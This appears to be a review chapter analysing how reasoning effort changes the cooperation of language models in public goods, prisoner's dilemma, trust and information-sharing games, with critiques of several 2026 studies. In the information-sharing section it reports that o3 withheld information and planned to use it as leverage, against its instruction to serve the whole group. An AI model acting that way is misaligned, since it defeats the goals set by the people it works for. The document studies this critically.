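Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, studied decisions by single models, including small versions of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. They first tested whether the models' preferences were consistent, using four requirements. One was transitivity, which means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Across several families, models met the requirements more often with thinking enabled. This is evidence that reasoning improves calculation, but it isn't evidence about generosity, because a perfectly altruistic player can have perfectly consistent preferences.

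Their next result may help explain where the selfish aim comes from. Without explicit instructions about what to aim for, the thinking models chose the option with the highest expected gain. Qwen3-4B, for example, switched almost completely from a sure sum to a gamble as soon as the gamble became worth more on average. GPT-4o may have adopted a similar aim on its own when it reasoned in steps. But nobody else loses anything in such a gamble, so maximising money there is not selfish.

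Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, to price ordinary objects. On average, it would sell an object for 5.17 but pay 7.89 to buy the same object, whereas people usually ask more as sellers than they would pay as buyers. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may have taught the model to favour fair prices over its own advantage. The same model can apparently maximise gains in some tasks and price generously in others, and the wording of the task may determine which it does.

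They also found that thinking made models more sensitive to emotional prompts. In judgments about legal blame, steering a model's internal activity towards anger tended to raise blame and punishment when thinking was on. With thinking off, this effect weakened, vanished or reversed in some models. A difference between thinking on and thinking off measured with one neutral prompt may therefore not hold for other prompts.

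*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models that answered directly or after reasoning privately. When they answered directly, the three larger models kept cooperating where the equilibrium choice was to defect, and only the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, defected. After private reasoning, the larger models' behavior in the prisoner's dilemma varied so much from run to run that the paper does not rank them. These games ran for several rounds, but in single-round tests too, an average over 100 trials can conceal two or three distinct patterns of reasoning. Thinking can also make almost no difference. In Affonso's games, most of which ran for ten rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time in one mode and 39.8 percent in the other.

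### When helping costs nothing

In the games so far, a model gives something up when it cooperates. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models in a setting where they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Copies could request and send pieces for free, and they kept whatever they sent. Each copy earned money only from its own completed tasks, but its instructions were to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A copy should therefore always help if it follows its instructions or puts any positive weight on the other copies' earnings.

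Yadav and colleagues measured each model against a simple program that requested, sent and submitted everything at once. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as the program, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent. Across eight models, general capability was almost uncorrelated with performance.

A model could do poorly because it refused to help or because it failed to ask for the right pieces. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When they automated requests, a model mainly had to send what others had asked for, and when they automated sending, it had to make requests and submit finished tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

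| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

The three OpenAI models in the table did very well when they didn't have to send anything, but very badly when sending was their main job. The gap between o3 and o3-mini also disappeared when requests were automatic. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information or delayed sending it.

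This is convincing for o3, because about 39 percent of its recorded private thoughts contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for o3-mini are harder to explain. It answered about 95 percent of requests when copies made their own, so automating the requests should have helped it. The automated system asked every holder for every missing piece, and o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages, which would be a failure of competence.

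Some of o3's withholding may rest on a misunderstanding. One of its thoughts reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But a sender keeps the information it sends. If o3 believed that sending used up its information, it was protecting its ability to finish tasks. Asking o3 what it would still hold after sending a piece would show whether it believed this.

A $1,000 bonus for each piece of information sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the program's total. This is what one would expect if o3 gave others' earnings almost no weight and needed only a small incentive to help. Spelling out the best procedure, which included sending information to anyone who asked, raised its output by 83 percent. Telling o3 to serve the group had not been enough, which makes it less likely that stating a cooperative aim will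 restore cooperation in reasoning models.

The study doesn't show that reasoning caused the withholding. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, yet it came close to the maximum when requests were automated. OpenAI trained o3 and o3-mini separately, so the difference between them could come from size, training or the amount of reasoning. Running o3-mini at each of its effort levels with requests automated would isolate the effect of reasoning.

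## Three effort settings of o3-mini in a game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three effort levels in a 15-round public goods game. Seven copies of a model played together. In every round, each copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other after contributing and a group whose members could not. The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people gradually moved to the group with sanctions even when they had at first preferred the other.

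### The rules and one worked round

Each player starts a round with 20 tokens, joins a group and contributes some number of tokens to that group's pot. The multiplier is 1.6, and only the group's members share the pot. Every player then has a second set of 20 tokens. Members of the group without sanctions keep them. Members of the other group may spend them, and each token spent either gives another member one token or takes three away. The payoff for the round is

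$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6\,C}{n} + 20 - g_i + r_i - 3p_i$$

where *c* is the player's contribution, *C* the total contributed in its group, *n* the number of members, *g* the tokens the player spent on sanctions, and *r* and *p* the reward and punishment tokens it received.

Suppose two players join the group with sanctions, and one contributes 15 tokens and the other 5. The pot of 20 becomes 32, so each gets 16. The larger contributor kept 5 tokens, so it now has 21. If it then spends one of its 20 sanction-stage tokens on a sanction and receives one reward, it ends the round with 21 + 19 + 1 = 41. Had it contributed nothing, its share would have been 4 and it would have had 24 tokens before sanctions, 3 more than it got by contributing 15.

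If all seven players contribute everything to the same pot and nobody punishes, each earns 52. If nobody contributes or punishes, each earns 40. Rewards only move tokens between players, but each token spent on punishment removes four from the group's total, one from the punisher and three from the target.

### The price of giving depends on who else joins

A contributed token returns 1.6/*n* to the contributor, so the net loss from contributing depends on group size. The last column shows the result of the earlier threshold formula, calculated without sanctions.

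| Members in the group | Return per token contributed | Effect on own earnings of giving all 20 | Weight on others needed to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | +12.0 | none |
| 2 | 0.80 | −4.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −9.3 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −13.6 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.23 | −15.4 | 0.56 |

A player alone in its group is in effect playing a harmony game. One o1-preview player worked this out in round 14, correctly calculating that it would earn 52 tokens if nobody else joined. It also wrongly claimed that full contribution was best whatever the others did. If one other player joined, contributing everything would lose it 4 tokens instead of gaining it 12.

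This means that universal free riding, which earns each player 40 tokens, is not always a Nash equilibrium (an outcome no player can improve on by changing only its own choice), although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat it as the game's equilibrium. If all seven players are in one group and give nothing, any of them could earn 52 tokens by moving to the empty group and contributing 20. The player would have to guess that the group will be empty, since the contribution prompt includes the group it has joined but not how many others joined that round.

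In a group of seven, a player who gives nothing instead of 20 tokens saves 15.4 tokens but loses 18 if each of the other six members assigns them one punishment token. A purely selfish player who expects that punishment should contribute everything, so high contributions in the group with sanctions are poor evidence of generosity.

### Reasoning models against the others

The main result compares different models. Four models not trained to reason at length (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. None of them ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as free riding. The reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens. The lowest was o1-mini, which started at a middling level, left the group that allowed sanctions and free rode in 69 percent of its choices. People in the 2006 experiment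 contributed 18.3 tokens. They also used punishment more than rewards, whereas every model did the opposite.

Earnings differ less clearly between the two kinds of model than contributions do. GPT-4o-mini earned 41.4 tokens a round, compared with 43.5 for o1-preview and 43.7 for o3-mini at low effort, because its players lost so much to punishment.

The four models also did some reasoning before they answered. The prompt for choosing a group instructed every model to "reason deeply about the best strategy", and the reply format called for written reasons before the choice of group. The comparison is therefore between models trained to reason and models that wrote a short justification when asked.

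### What changed between low, medium and high

The o3-mini results hold the weights fixed. Here "high contributions" are those of 15 tokens or more.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Average contribution (of 20) | 9.28 | 11.07 | 12.57 |
| Free riding, share of choices | 7% | 0% | 30% |
| High contributions, share of choices | 0% | 11% | 66% |
| Chose the group with sanctions | 43% | 100% | 70% |
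| Punishment tokens per reward token | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Earnings per player over 15 rounds | 660 | 644 | 554 |
| Cost of one run | $1.99 | $2.41 | $8.39 |

o3-mini contributed more on average at higher effort settings, the opposite of the between-model result. From the averages alone, a reader would conclude that reasoning made the model slightly more generous.

The other rows are different, and their published figures fit a simple pattern. If low-effort players gave 10 tokens in 93 percent of choices and nothing in the rest, the average would be 9.28. If medium-effort players gave 10 tokens in 89 percent of choices and 20 in the rest, it would be 11.07. Both match the reported averages to two decimal places, so at these settings o3-mini nearly always contributed half of its endowment. The paper prints the reasons of a medium-effort player that gave 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. In the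 first round, it explained that this balanced its own benefit and the group's, and later that it matched what everyone else had been doing.

At high effort, contributions of about half the tokens almost disappeared. The player gave 15 or more tokens in 69 of the 105 choices, 5 or fewer in 31, and between 6 and 14 in only 5. The average of 12.57 tokens was therefore close to very few of the actual choices.

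The group a player had joined probably explains most of the swing. Players at high effort chose the group without sanctions 31 times and free rode 31 times. These are much more likely to be the same choices than a coincidence, which would mean that players gave nothing when nobody could punish them and most of their tokens when somebody could. At low effort o3-mini didn't make this distinction. It chose the group without sanctions in 57 percent of cases and free rode in only 7 percent, so in at least about half of all its choices it contributed in the group without sanctions.

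Effort therefore affects contributions partly through the choice of group. A player's group determines whether free riding is risky, and the number of members determines how much giving costs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that at low and medium effort, all seven players settled on one group or the other and so shared one pot. The 43 percent at low effort probably averages over runs that settled on different groups. At high effort, membership changed from round to round, and an average of about five players shared the pot with sanctions. The cost of giving and the risk of punishment therefore differed across the three averages in the table. Placing all seven players in one group at every effort level would remove both differences.

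### Better calculation, or less concern for others?

A selfish player who foresaw punishment would contribute nothing without sanctions and nearly everything with them. So would a player who cared somewhat about others, but put less weight on their payoffs than the 0.56 needed to contribute without sanctions in a group of seven. Either player could also have given 10 tokens at low effort, as o3-mini did.

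But we can infer almost nothing from o3-mini's low-effort choices about how much weight it puts on others. In the simple model of choice, a precise player gives either 0 or 20, and an imprecise one scatters its contributions across the range. o3-mini repeatedly gave exactly 10, which fits neither pattern. It seems to have followed a rule, "give half", that a selfish player could follow as easily as a generous one. We can't say that more effort lowered o3-mini's concern for others without knowing what that concern was at low effort.

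A harmony version of the game would help show whether o3-mini responds to payoffs at low effort. With seven players in one group and a multiplier of 8, each contributed token would return 1.14 to the contributor. If o3-mini still gave 10, its contribution would be a habit that ignores the payoffs. If it gave 20, it would be responding to the payoffs, and giving 10 in the original game would need another explanation, such as a tendency to match the other players.

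At high effort, o3-mini players did poorly because of punishment, and the rules of the game allow a rough estimate of how much they received. Without punishment, the average player would earn 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token contributed, since a contributed token becomes 1.6. At high effort that comes to about 47.5 tokens a round, but players earned about 37. Only punishment can account for the missing 10.6 tokens. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, so the average player received about 2.6 punishment tokens a round, compared with about 0.4 at low effort and 0.9 at medium.

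High-effort players therefore earned less than the 40 tokens a round they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. If all 31 free-riding choices were in the group without sanctions, the players who made them earned 40 tokens each time, and members of the other group averaged about 36 despite contributing nearly 18 tokens each. GPT-4o contributed only about one token more on average than o3-mini at high effort, but it hardly ever punished and earned 48.

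Heavy punishment is hard to explain as selfish calculation. A punisher pays immediately, and it cannot build a reputation for toughness because the experimenters shuffled the players' labels every round. It gains only if the players it punishes contribute more later while they are still in its group, and free riders could leave. Being better at calculating one's own payoff would more plausibly have reduced punishment than increased it.

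### One run at high effort

All of this depends on a single run at the high setting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the low and medium settings five times each, but say they ran the high setting only once because of its cost. Four more runs would have cost about $34 at their prices.

The run's 105 choices are not independent, because all seven players see the results of earlier rounds, and an accident in the first round can affect the other fourteen. One o1-mini player joined the group with sanctions in round 1, contributed 10 tokens, and was punished so heavily that it finished the round 10.7 tokens in debt. It then moved to the other group and free rode. It might have stayed if the others had been more lenient. A second run of o3-mini at high effort could have settled into steady contributions or collapsed.

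Other single runs in the paper suggest how much results can vary between runs. As a check, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules one at a time and ran each variation once with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini. Llama's average contribution stayed within about half a token of 18.7 in every variation that kept the 20-token endowment. But o1-mini, whose five original runs averaged 5.4 tokens, gave 4.0 when the multiplier fell to 1.2 and 1.4 when it rose to 2.5. A higher multiplier returns more to the giver for each token contributed, so chance is a more likely cause of the lower contribution than the rules. One run is least informative for a model that swings between extremes, as o3-mini did at high effort.

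The comparison between low and medium effort is more reliable, but the model may have reasoned only slightly more at medium effort than at low. A run at medium effort cost 21 percent more than one at low effort, while a run at high effort cost more than four times as much. The cost includes the text of the prompts, so it is an imprecise measure of reasoning, but it suggests that most of the extra reasoning came at high effort, the one setting that nobody repeated. The gap in earnings between low and medium effort, 660 against 644 tokens, is also weak evidence of a difference, given standard deviations of 30 and 63.

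### What the players' stated reasons can show

Each player wrote a justification for every choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these justifications into 15 kinds of reason, such as free riding, risk aversion or fostering cooperation, and grouped the kinds into four families. A justification could belong to several.

The models showed four patterns of behaviour. The four models without built-in reasoning became more cooperative over time, while o1-mini became less cooperative. o3-mini barely changed at low and medium effort but was unstable at high effort, as was o1-preview. The table gives the share of contribution decisions in which players cited each family of reasons.

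| Family of reasons | More cooperative | Less cooperative | No change | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (own payoff, equilibrium, free riding) | 86% | 92% | 41% | 79% |
| Social (cooperation, norms, reputation) | 95% | 33% | 85% | 73% |
| Risk (uncertainty, complexity, retaliation) | 26% | 6% | 68% | 68% |
| Control (influencing others, experimenting) | 24% | 13% | 30% | 5% |

Players that free rode and players that contributed cited economic reasons about equally often, but they differed in whether they also mentioned cooperation. A stated wish to earn more therefore doesn't predict free riding, and in some cases it led players to contribute because of an apparent mistake in reasoning. One Llama player gave all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", although in a group of seven each token it contributed returned only 0.23. It also hoped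 for rewards, which could have made up the difference, but it was wrong to think that raising the project's earnings would by itself raise its own payoff.

Economic reasons rise from 41 percent in the no-change column to 79 percent in the unstable one, which is the closest the coding comes to comparing effort levels. The rise is consistent with o3-mini giving half by habit at low effort and working out payoffs at high effort, but it may have nothing to do with effort, because the unstable column combines one run of o3-mini with one run of o1-preview, a separate model. Sorting the same texts by effort level would be a simple improvement.

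The comparison is also partly circular. The researchers defined the patterns by how much players contributed, so we would expect players in the free-riding pattern to mention free riding more often. In the finer categories, many percentages are identical across several patterns, down to the decimal, and some exceed the percentage for the family they belong to. Among o1-mini's contribution decisions, for example, the risk family is at 6.3 percent but risk aversion alone is at 20.8 percent. These look like pooled or filled-in values, and only the figures with confidence intervals deserve any trust.

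Even perfect coding of the stated reasons would leave the cause of a choice uncertain. A reasoning model does its reasoning out of sight before it replies, and the justification in its reply may be written after the choice is made. In round 15, an o1-preview player wrote that it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10. The prompt also shows each player its own reasons from the previous five rounds, so a repeated reason may be partly copied. Experimenters could replace these recorded reasons while leaving the recorded choices alone. If the next contributions changed, the stated reasons would be partly causing the players' choices.

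### Graded effort in later models

No published experiment seems to have rerun the public goods game at different effort levels with GPT-5 or its successors, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, Claude or Qwen. The closest test uses a Gemini model in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each player how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0 to 100 percent, and measured how often it cooperated.

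Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 3 and its partner got nothing. Suppose a player takes a similarity score of 70 percent to mean a 70 percent chance that its partner will mirror a decision to cooperate, and expects its partner to defect in all other cases. Cooperating then earns 1.4 points on average and defecting earns 1. In general, cooperating earns 2*X* − 1 points more than defecting at similarity *X*, so a selfish player who reasons this way should cooperate when similarity is above 50 percent. The similarity score corresponds to the mirroring probability *r* in the earlier discussion of players who treat their own choice as evidence about others.

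Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four settings, from no reasoning to high. At every setting, it broadly defected when similarity was low and cooperated when similarity was high. At high effort it switched very abruptly, close to what the calculation implies. At low effort it switched over the widest range of similarity scores.

This is the pattern expected if choice precision rises while aims stay fixed. With λ at 2, the logit rule gives cooperation rates of 31 percent at a similarity of 30 percent and 69 percent at a similarity of 70 percent. With λ at 20, the rates are almost 0 and almost 100 percent, and the crossing point stays at 50. The fit isn't perfect, because cooperation changed more gradually with similarity at low effort than with reasoning off, and a steady rise in precision would make the change sharper at low effort. With reasoning off, the experimenters also removed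 the request for written reasoning from the prompt. Each similarity score had ten answers, so the standard error is up to about 16 percentage points.

The experiment cannot show whether effort changes a model's disposition, because the prompt told every player to maximise its own points. In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o may have introduced that selfish aim itself while reasoning. When similarity was not mentioned, eight of the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected essentially every time, as newer models had in an earlier benchmark, *CoopEval* (2026). Only GPT-4o mixed its choices. Either the instruction had a strong effect or newer models defect with little encouragement. Kundu and colleagues used low effort wherever they could set it. A model that always defects at low effort cannot cooperate less at high effort, so a graded test of disposition needs either a prompt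 that does not give the players an aim or a model that sometimes cooperates at low effort.

Two other experiments vary effort in settings that only loosely resemble social dilemmas. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played 18 games of Avalon, a team game of hidden roles and deception, across low, medium and high effort. Average thinking time per decision rose from 7.5 seconds at low effort to 37.5 at medium and 107 at high, a much larger increase than o3-mini's prices suggest for the step from low to medium. But a player who helps its team in Avalon also helps itself. *SCARCE* (2026) had coding agents bid against each other for jobs and ran GPT-5.6 Luna at high and maximum effort. Its bidding strategies were more varied at maximum effort, but relational and coalition behaviours stayed at zero in both conditions.

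## Repeated games with written reasoning on and off

In a one-shot public goods game, better calculation and weaker concern for others can both lower contributions. A long repeated game helps separate these two causes, because a selfish player that calculates well should keep cooperating with partners who reciprocate.

### Seven models over 500 rounds

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind. Two or three copies of the same open model played each other in one of four games. The prompt gave a 99 percent probability of another round and instructed each copy to maximise its own total payoff in the long run.

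The experiments included the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player can entrust money to another, who may share the returns or keep them. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the player with the lower claim gets 2 points extra and the other loses 2. If both claim 5, either can gain a point by claiming 4 instead.

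The last column of the table applies the grim-trigger condition to these payoffs. It gives the lowest chance of another round at which a selfish player should cooperate with partners who would respond to one defection by defecting in every later round.

| Game | All cooperate | Defect against cooperators | All defect | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 200 | 300 | 100 | 50% |
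| Public goods game | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Trust game | 10 | 20 | 4 | 62.5% |

At 99 percent, cooperation can benefit a selfish player in all four games. The prompt also gives the models a selfish aim, so the experiment measures how well they pursue that aim more than how much they care for others.

Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds each copy could see, from none to 80, and ran each combination three times. They count 378,000 reasoning traces, which is exactly 500 for every run, so the games seem always to have lasted 500 rounds. With a real 99 percent chance of continuing after each round, they would have lasted 100 rounds on average. The models didn't know the length in advance, so this shouldn't have changed their incentives.

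With written reasoning on, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 pairs of model and game as the model could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92 percent of its prisoner's dilemma choices when it could see two rounds and in 21 percent when it could see 80. In the other ten pairs, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more.

To test whether reasoning contributed to the decline, they repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for the action alone. The weights stayed the same, but the new prompt also dropped the instruction to think "based on the game rules, past rounds, and your long-term objective". Some of the difference may therefore come from the instruction to consider past rounds.

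### Cooperation with 80 rounds visible

In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100 percent of its choices without written reasoning and in 6.9 percent with it. This result comes from a table in which Liu and colleagues list, for each model, the game where reasoning lowered cooperation the most. They chose these games because several models cooperate fully in the easier games with or without reasoning, which shrinks the average effect. But this selection makes the effect look larger than it usually is. The full results, from their appendix, give the cooperation rate without reasoning and then with it.

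| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98 | 85 → 8 | 100 → 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 0 → 53 | 100 → 35 | 0 → 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 → 85 | 100 → 50 | 18 → 17 | 45 → 35 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 70 → 46 | 67 → 100 | 10 → 2 |
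| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 → 21 | 14 → 5 | 11 → 3 | 21 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 | 16 → 13 | 2 → 7 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17 pairs, the same in seven and higher in four. The median change was a fall of 2.6 points, and the average was a fall of about 10 points, or about 7 without Llama's trust game. Reasoning tends to lower cooperation here, but it makes little difference in a typical pair and a very large difference in a few.

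Some of the large changes were increases in cooperation with reasoning on. Gemma never contributed in the public goods game without reasoning, and contributed about half the time with it. Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 67 percent of its traveler's dilemma choices without reasoning and in all of them with it.

Where cooperation fell sharply, reasoning also lowered the models' scores. Llama earned 10 points a round in the trust game without reasoning and 4.7 with it, barely more than the 4 points for mutual defection. It had instructions to maximise its own total, so reasoning made it worse at the task. Greater skill in pursuing its own payoff can't explain the drop, and neither can a loss of concern for its partner, because even a purely selfish player would prefer 10 points to 4.7.

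Qwen's play in the traveler's dilemma changed less than the drop in its cooperation rate suggests. Its earnings fell only from 4.85 points to 3.97, so both copies were probably claiming 4 in most rounds. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation, so a claim of 4 is scored the same as a claim of 2.

### Cooperation with no history

The runs in which models could not see past rounds are the study's closest match to a one-shot game. Players who can't see each other's past moves can't reward or punish them, so a selfish player should defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models defected more often with reasoning on. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

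| Model | No reasoning, no history | Reasoning, no history | Reasoning, one round visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9 | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 36.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100.0 | 37.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8 | 42.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0 | 47.4 | 99.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100.0 | 54.4 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 |

These results are what we would expect if reasoning improved the models' calculation without changing their aims. Without reasoning, the models cooperated whether or not cooperation could be rewarded, as if following a fixed rule. With reasoning, they cooperated much less when no reward was possible, and almost always when a single round of memory made reward possible. If reasoning had made the models less willing to help their partners, we would not expect cooperation to return to 100 percent.

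Gemma's first-round choices strengthen the case. With one round of memory, Gemma cooperated in 100.0 percent of 3,000 choices, which allows for at most one defection, so it cooperated in the first round as well. There is no history to see in that round, so the only relevant difference in the prompt was the number of past rounds the player was told it could see.

Unless Liu and colleagues changed the standard wording, though, the prompt was confusing in the runs without history because it still stated that each player's action would be visible to the other in future rounds. This may have led some models to cooperate, which could explain why most rates in the middle column are well above zero.

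### Problems with the no-reasoning data

The two GPT-OSS models probably kept reasoning in both conditions. OpenAI's effort settings for these reasoning models run from low to high, with no off setting. Liu and colleagues changed only the prompt, and asking a model to output only the action doesn't stop it from reasoning before it answers.

The results are consistent with hidden reasoning continuing in the GPT-OSS models. As the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation by these models fell by an average of 51 points with written reasoning and 50 without it. For the other five models, the average falls were 17 points with written reasoning and 1 point without it. If hidden reasoning did continue in the GPT-OSS models, their results support the claim that reasoning and long histories together reduce cooperation, and the no-reasoning test understates the effect.

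The runs with three rounds visible have a different problem. Without reasoning, several models behaved one way when they could see two or five rounds and a completely different way when they could see three. Their three-round figures closely match their figures with reasoning on.

| Model and game | No reasoning, 2 rounds | No reasoning, 3 rounds | No reasoning, 5 rounds | Reasoning, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
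| Gemma, public goods game | 0.0 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemma, trust game | 5.7 | 52.1 | 0.3 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 100.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout, traveler's dilemma | 0.7 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| Mistral, public goods game | 100.0 | 74.7 | 99.9 | 71.0 |

There is no obvious reason for a model to play so differently with exactly three rounds in view. The most likely explanation is that the experimenters ran these games with a prompt that allowed reasoning. That would not affect the results at 80 rounds, but it makes the jumps at three rounds poor evidence of how unstable models are without reasoning.

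Some of the instability is real. Without reasoning, Mistral cooperated in 3 percent of its trust game choices when it could see five rounds and in 73 percent when it could see 40. The three runs with 40 rounds visible had a standard deviation of 38.5 points. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma was 67 percent with a standard deviation of 46.9 points, which must come from two runs near 100 percent and one near zero. Small chance differences early in a game can determine how the rest of it goes, and three runs are too few to average them out.

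In Liu and colleagues' data, the standard deviation exceeds 20 points in ten of the 252 results without reasoning and nine of the 252 with it. These figures don't support their claim that removing reasoning causes this instability.

### Reacting to the record

All the players in a game were copies of one model with the same prompt, so turning reasoning on changed every player at once. We can't tell from these runs whether a model that reasons defects more against a given partner, or whether two models that reason make each other less cooperative. Pairing a copy that reasons with one that doesn't would separate these explanations.

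Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for memory, with reasoning on throughout. In the trust game, they paired a copy of each model that could see two rounds with a copy that could see 80. The copy with the longer memory cooperated less in all five models, by 10 to 28 points, so a long record does make a model less cooperative towards the same partner.

They also tested whether the content of the record matters or only its length. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent for Llama and from 9.5 to 84.0 percent for Gemma, but recovered to only 36.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. The weights, the stated aim and the request for reasoning were unchanged, so Llama cooperated more because of the evidence about its partner. Pessimism about the partner therefore explains the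 original fall much better than a change in Llama's preferences does.

A reasoning model that reads a long list of defections will often conclude, reasonably, that its partner will defect again, but it is a mistake to treat the pattern as fixed. In one trace from round 256 of a trust game, Gemma writes that its opponent consistently defects and concludes that it should keep defecting too, for 4 points a round. It doesn't consider whether cooperating for a few rounds might bring back the 10 points a round.

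To measure this difference in outlook, Liu and colleagues counted words from two lists in the reasoning. One list had forward-looking terms such as "future", "signal" and "reputation", and the other had backward-looking or defensive terms such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 percent of the counted words in pairs where cooperation survived and 34 percent in pairs where it declined.

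The measure is crude. Llama-4-Scout wrote that it cooperated because both players had consistently made the highest claim, but "consistently" is on the backward-looking list, so the word counted against it. A model that sees many defections also has less cooperation to write about, so the behaviour may shape the vocabulary. Only an experiment that changes the reasoning can show which influences the other.

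### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues tried such an experiment on Mistral-7B, one of two models whose cooperation declined with memory in all four games. They collected reasoning that six models wrote in the public goods game and had Llama-3.3-70B score 12,000 samples for how forward-looking, coherent and specific they were. After further filtering, they trained Mistral on 1,751 of these samples. The table gives Mistral's cooperation rates in percent with 80 rounds visible.

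| Game | Original, no reasoning | Original, reasoning | Trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (used in training) | 100.0 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Trust game | 44.9 | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 18.1 | 16.6 | 95.9 |

Mistral reasoned in writing both before and after training, under the same 500-word limit, yet it cooperated far more afterwards. If the training changed only its style of reasoning, then what a model reasons about affects cooperation more than whether it reasons. That would explain why turning reasoning on lowers cooperation in one model and raises it in another. It would also mean that studies varying only the amount of reasoning miss the more important variable.

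There are good reasons to doubt that only the style changed. The experimenters did not select the samples by the action chosen, but 98 percent of them ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught Mistral to cooperate. Mistral could also have succeeded in two of the three new games by repeating the label it had learned, because the appendix lists A0 as the cooperative action in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game.

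The traveler's dilemma is the better test because its cooperative claim is A3 and its most competitive claim is A0. Cooperation rose from 17 to 96 percent, which copying a label can't explain. But the result was less stable than in the other games. At some history lengths, one or two of the eight runs collapsed into undercutting.

A model that looks ahead should also stop cooperating when cooperation no longer benefits it. The published results for the trained Mistral cover only games against its own copies with at least two rounds visible, where cooperating always benefits it. Testing it with no visible history, or against a partner that always defects, would show whether it now calculates better or cooperates regardless of the situation.

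The training changed Mistral's weights, so this isn't a same-weights comparison. Experimenters could get closer to one by giving a single model two prompts that ask for equally long reasoning, one about how the partner is likely to respond and the other about past moves.

### When the end of the game is uncertain

Two other studies used repeated games with a random end and a shorter horizon. *CoopEval* tested Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning and with none, in the same four kinds of game, against a mixture of six models. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another. Players saw the last three rounds and had instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini earned 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

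In one-shot versions of the games, Gemini nearly always defected and earned about 0.1 in both settings. So even without written reasoning, it could distinguish games that reward cooperation from games that don't. Payoffs are an indirect measure of cooperation, though, because a player can also earn a lot by exploiting generous partners.

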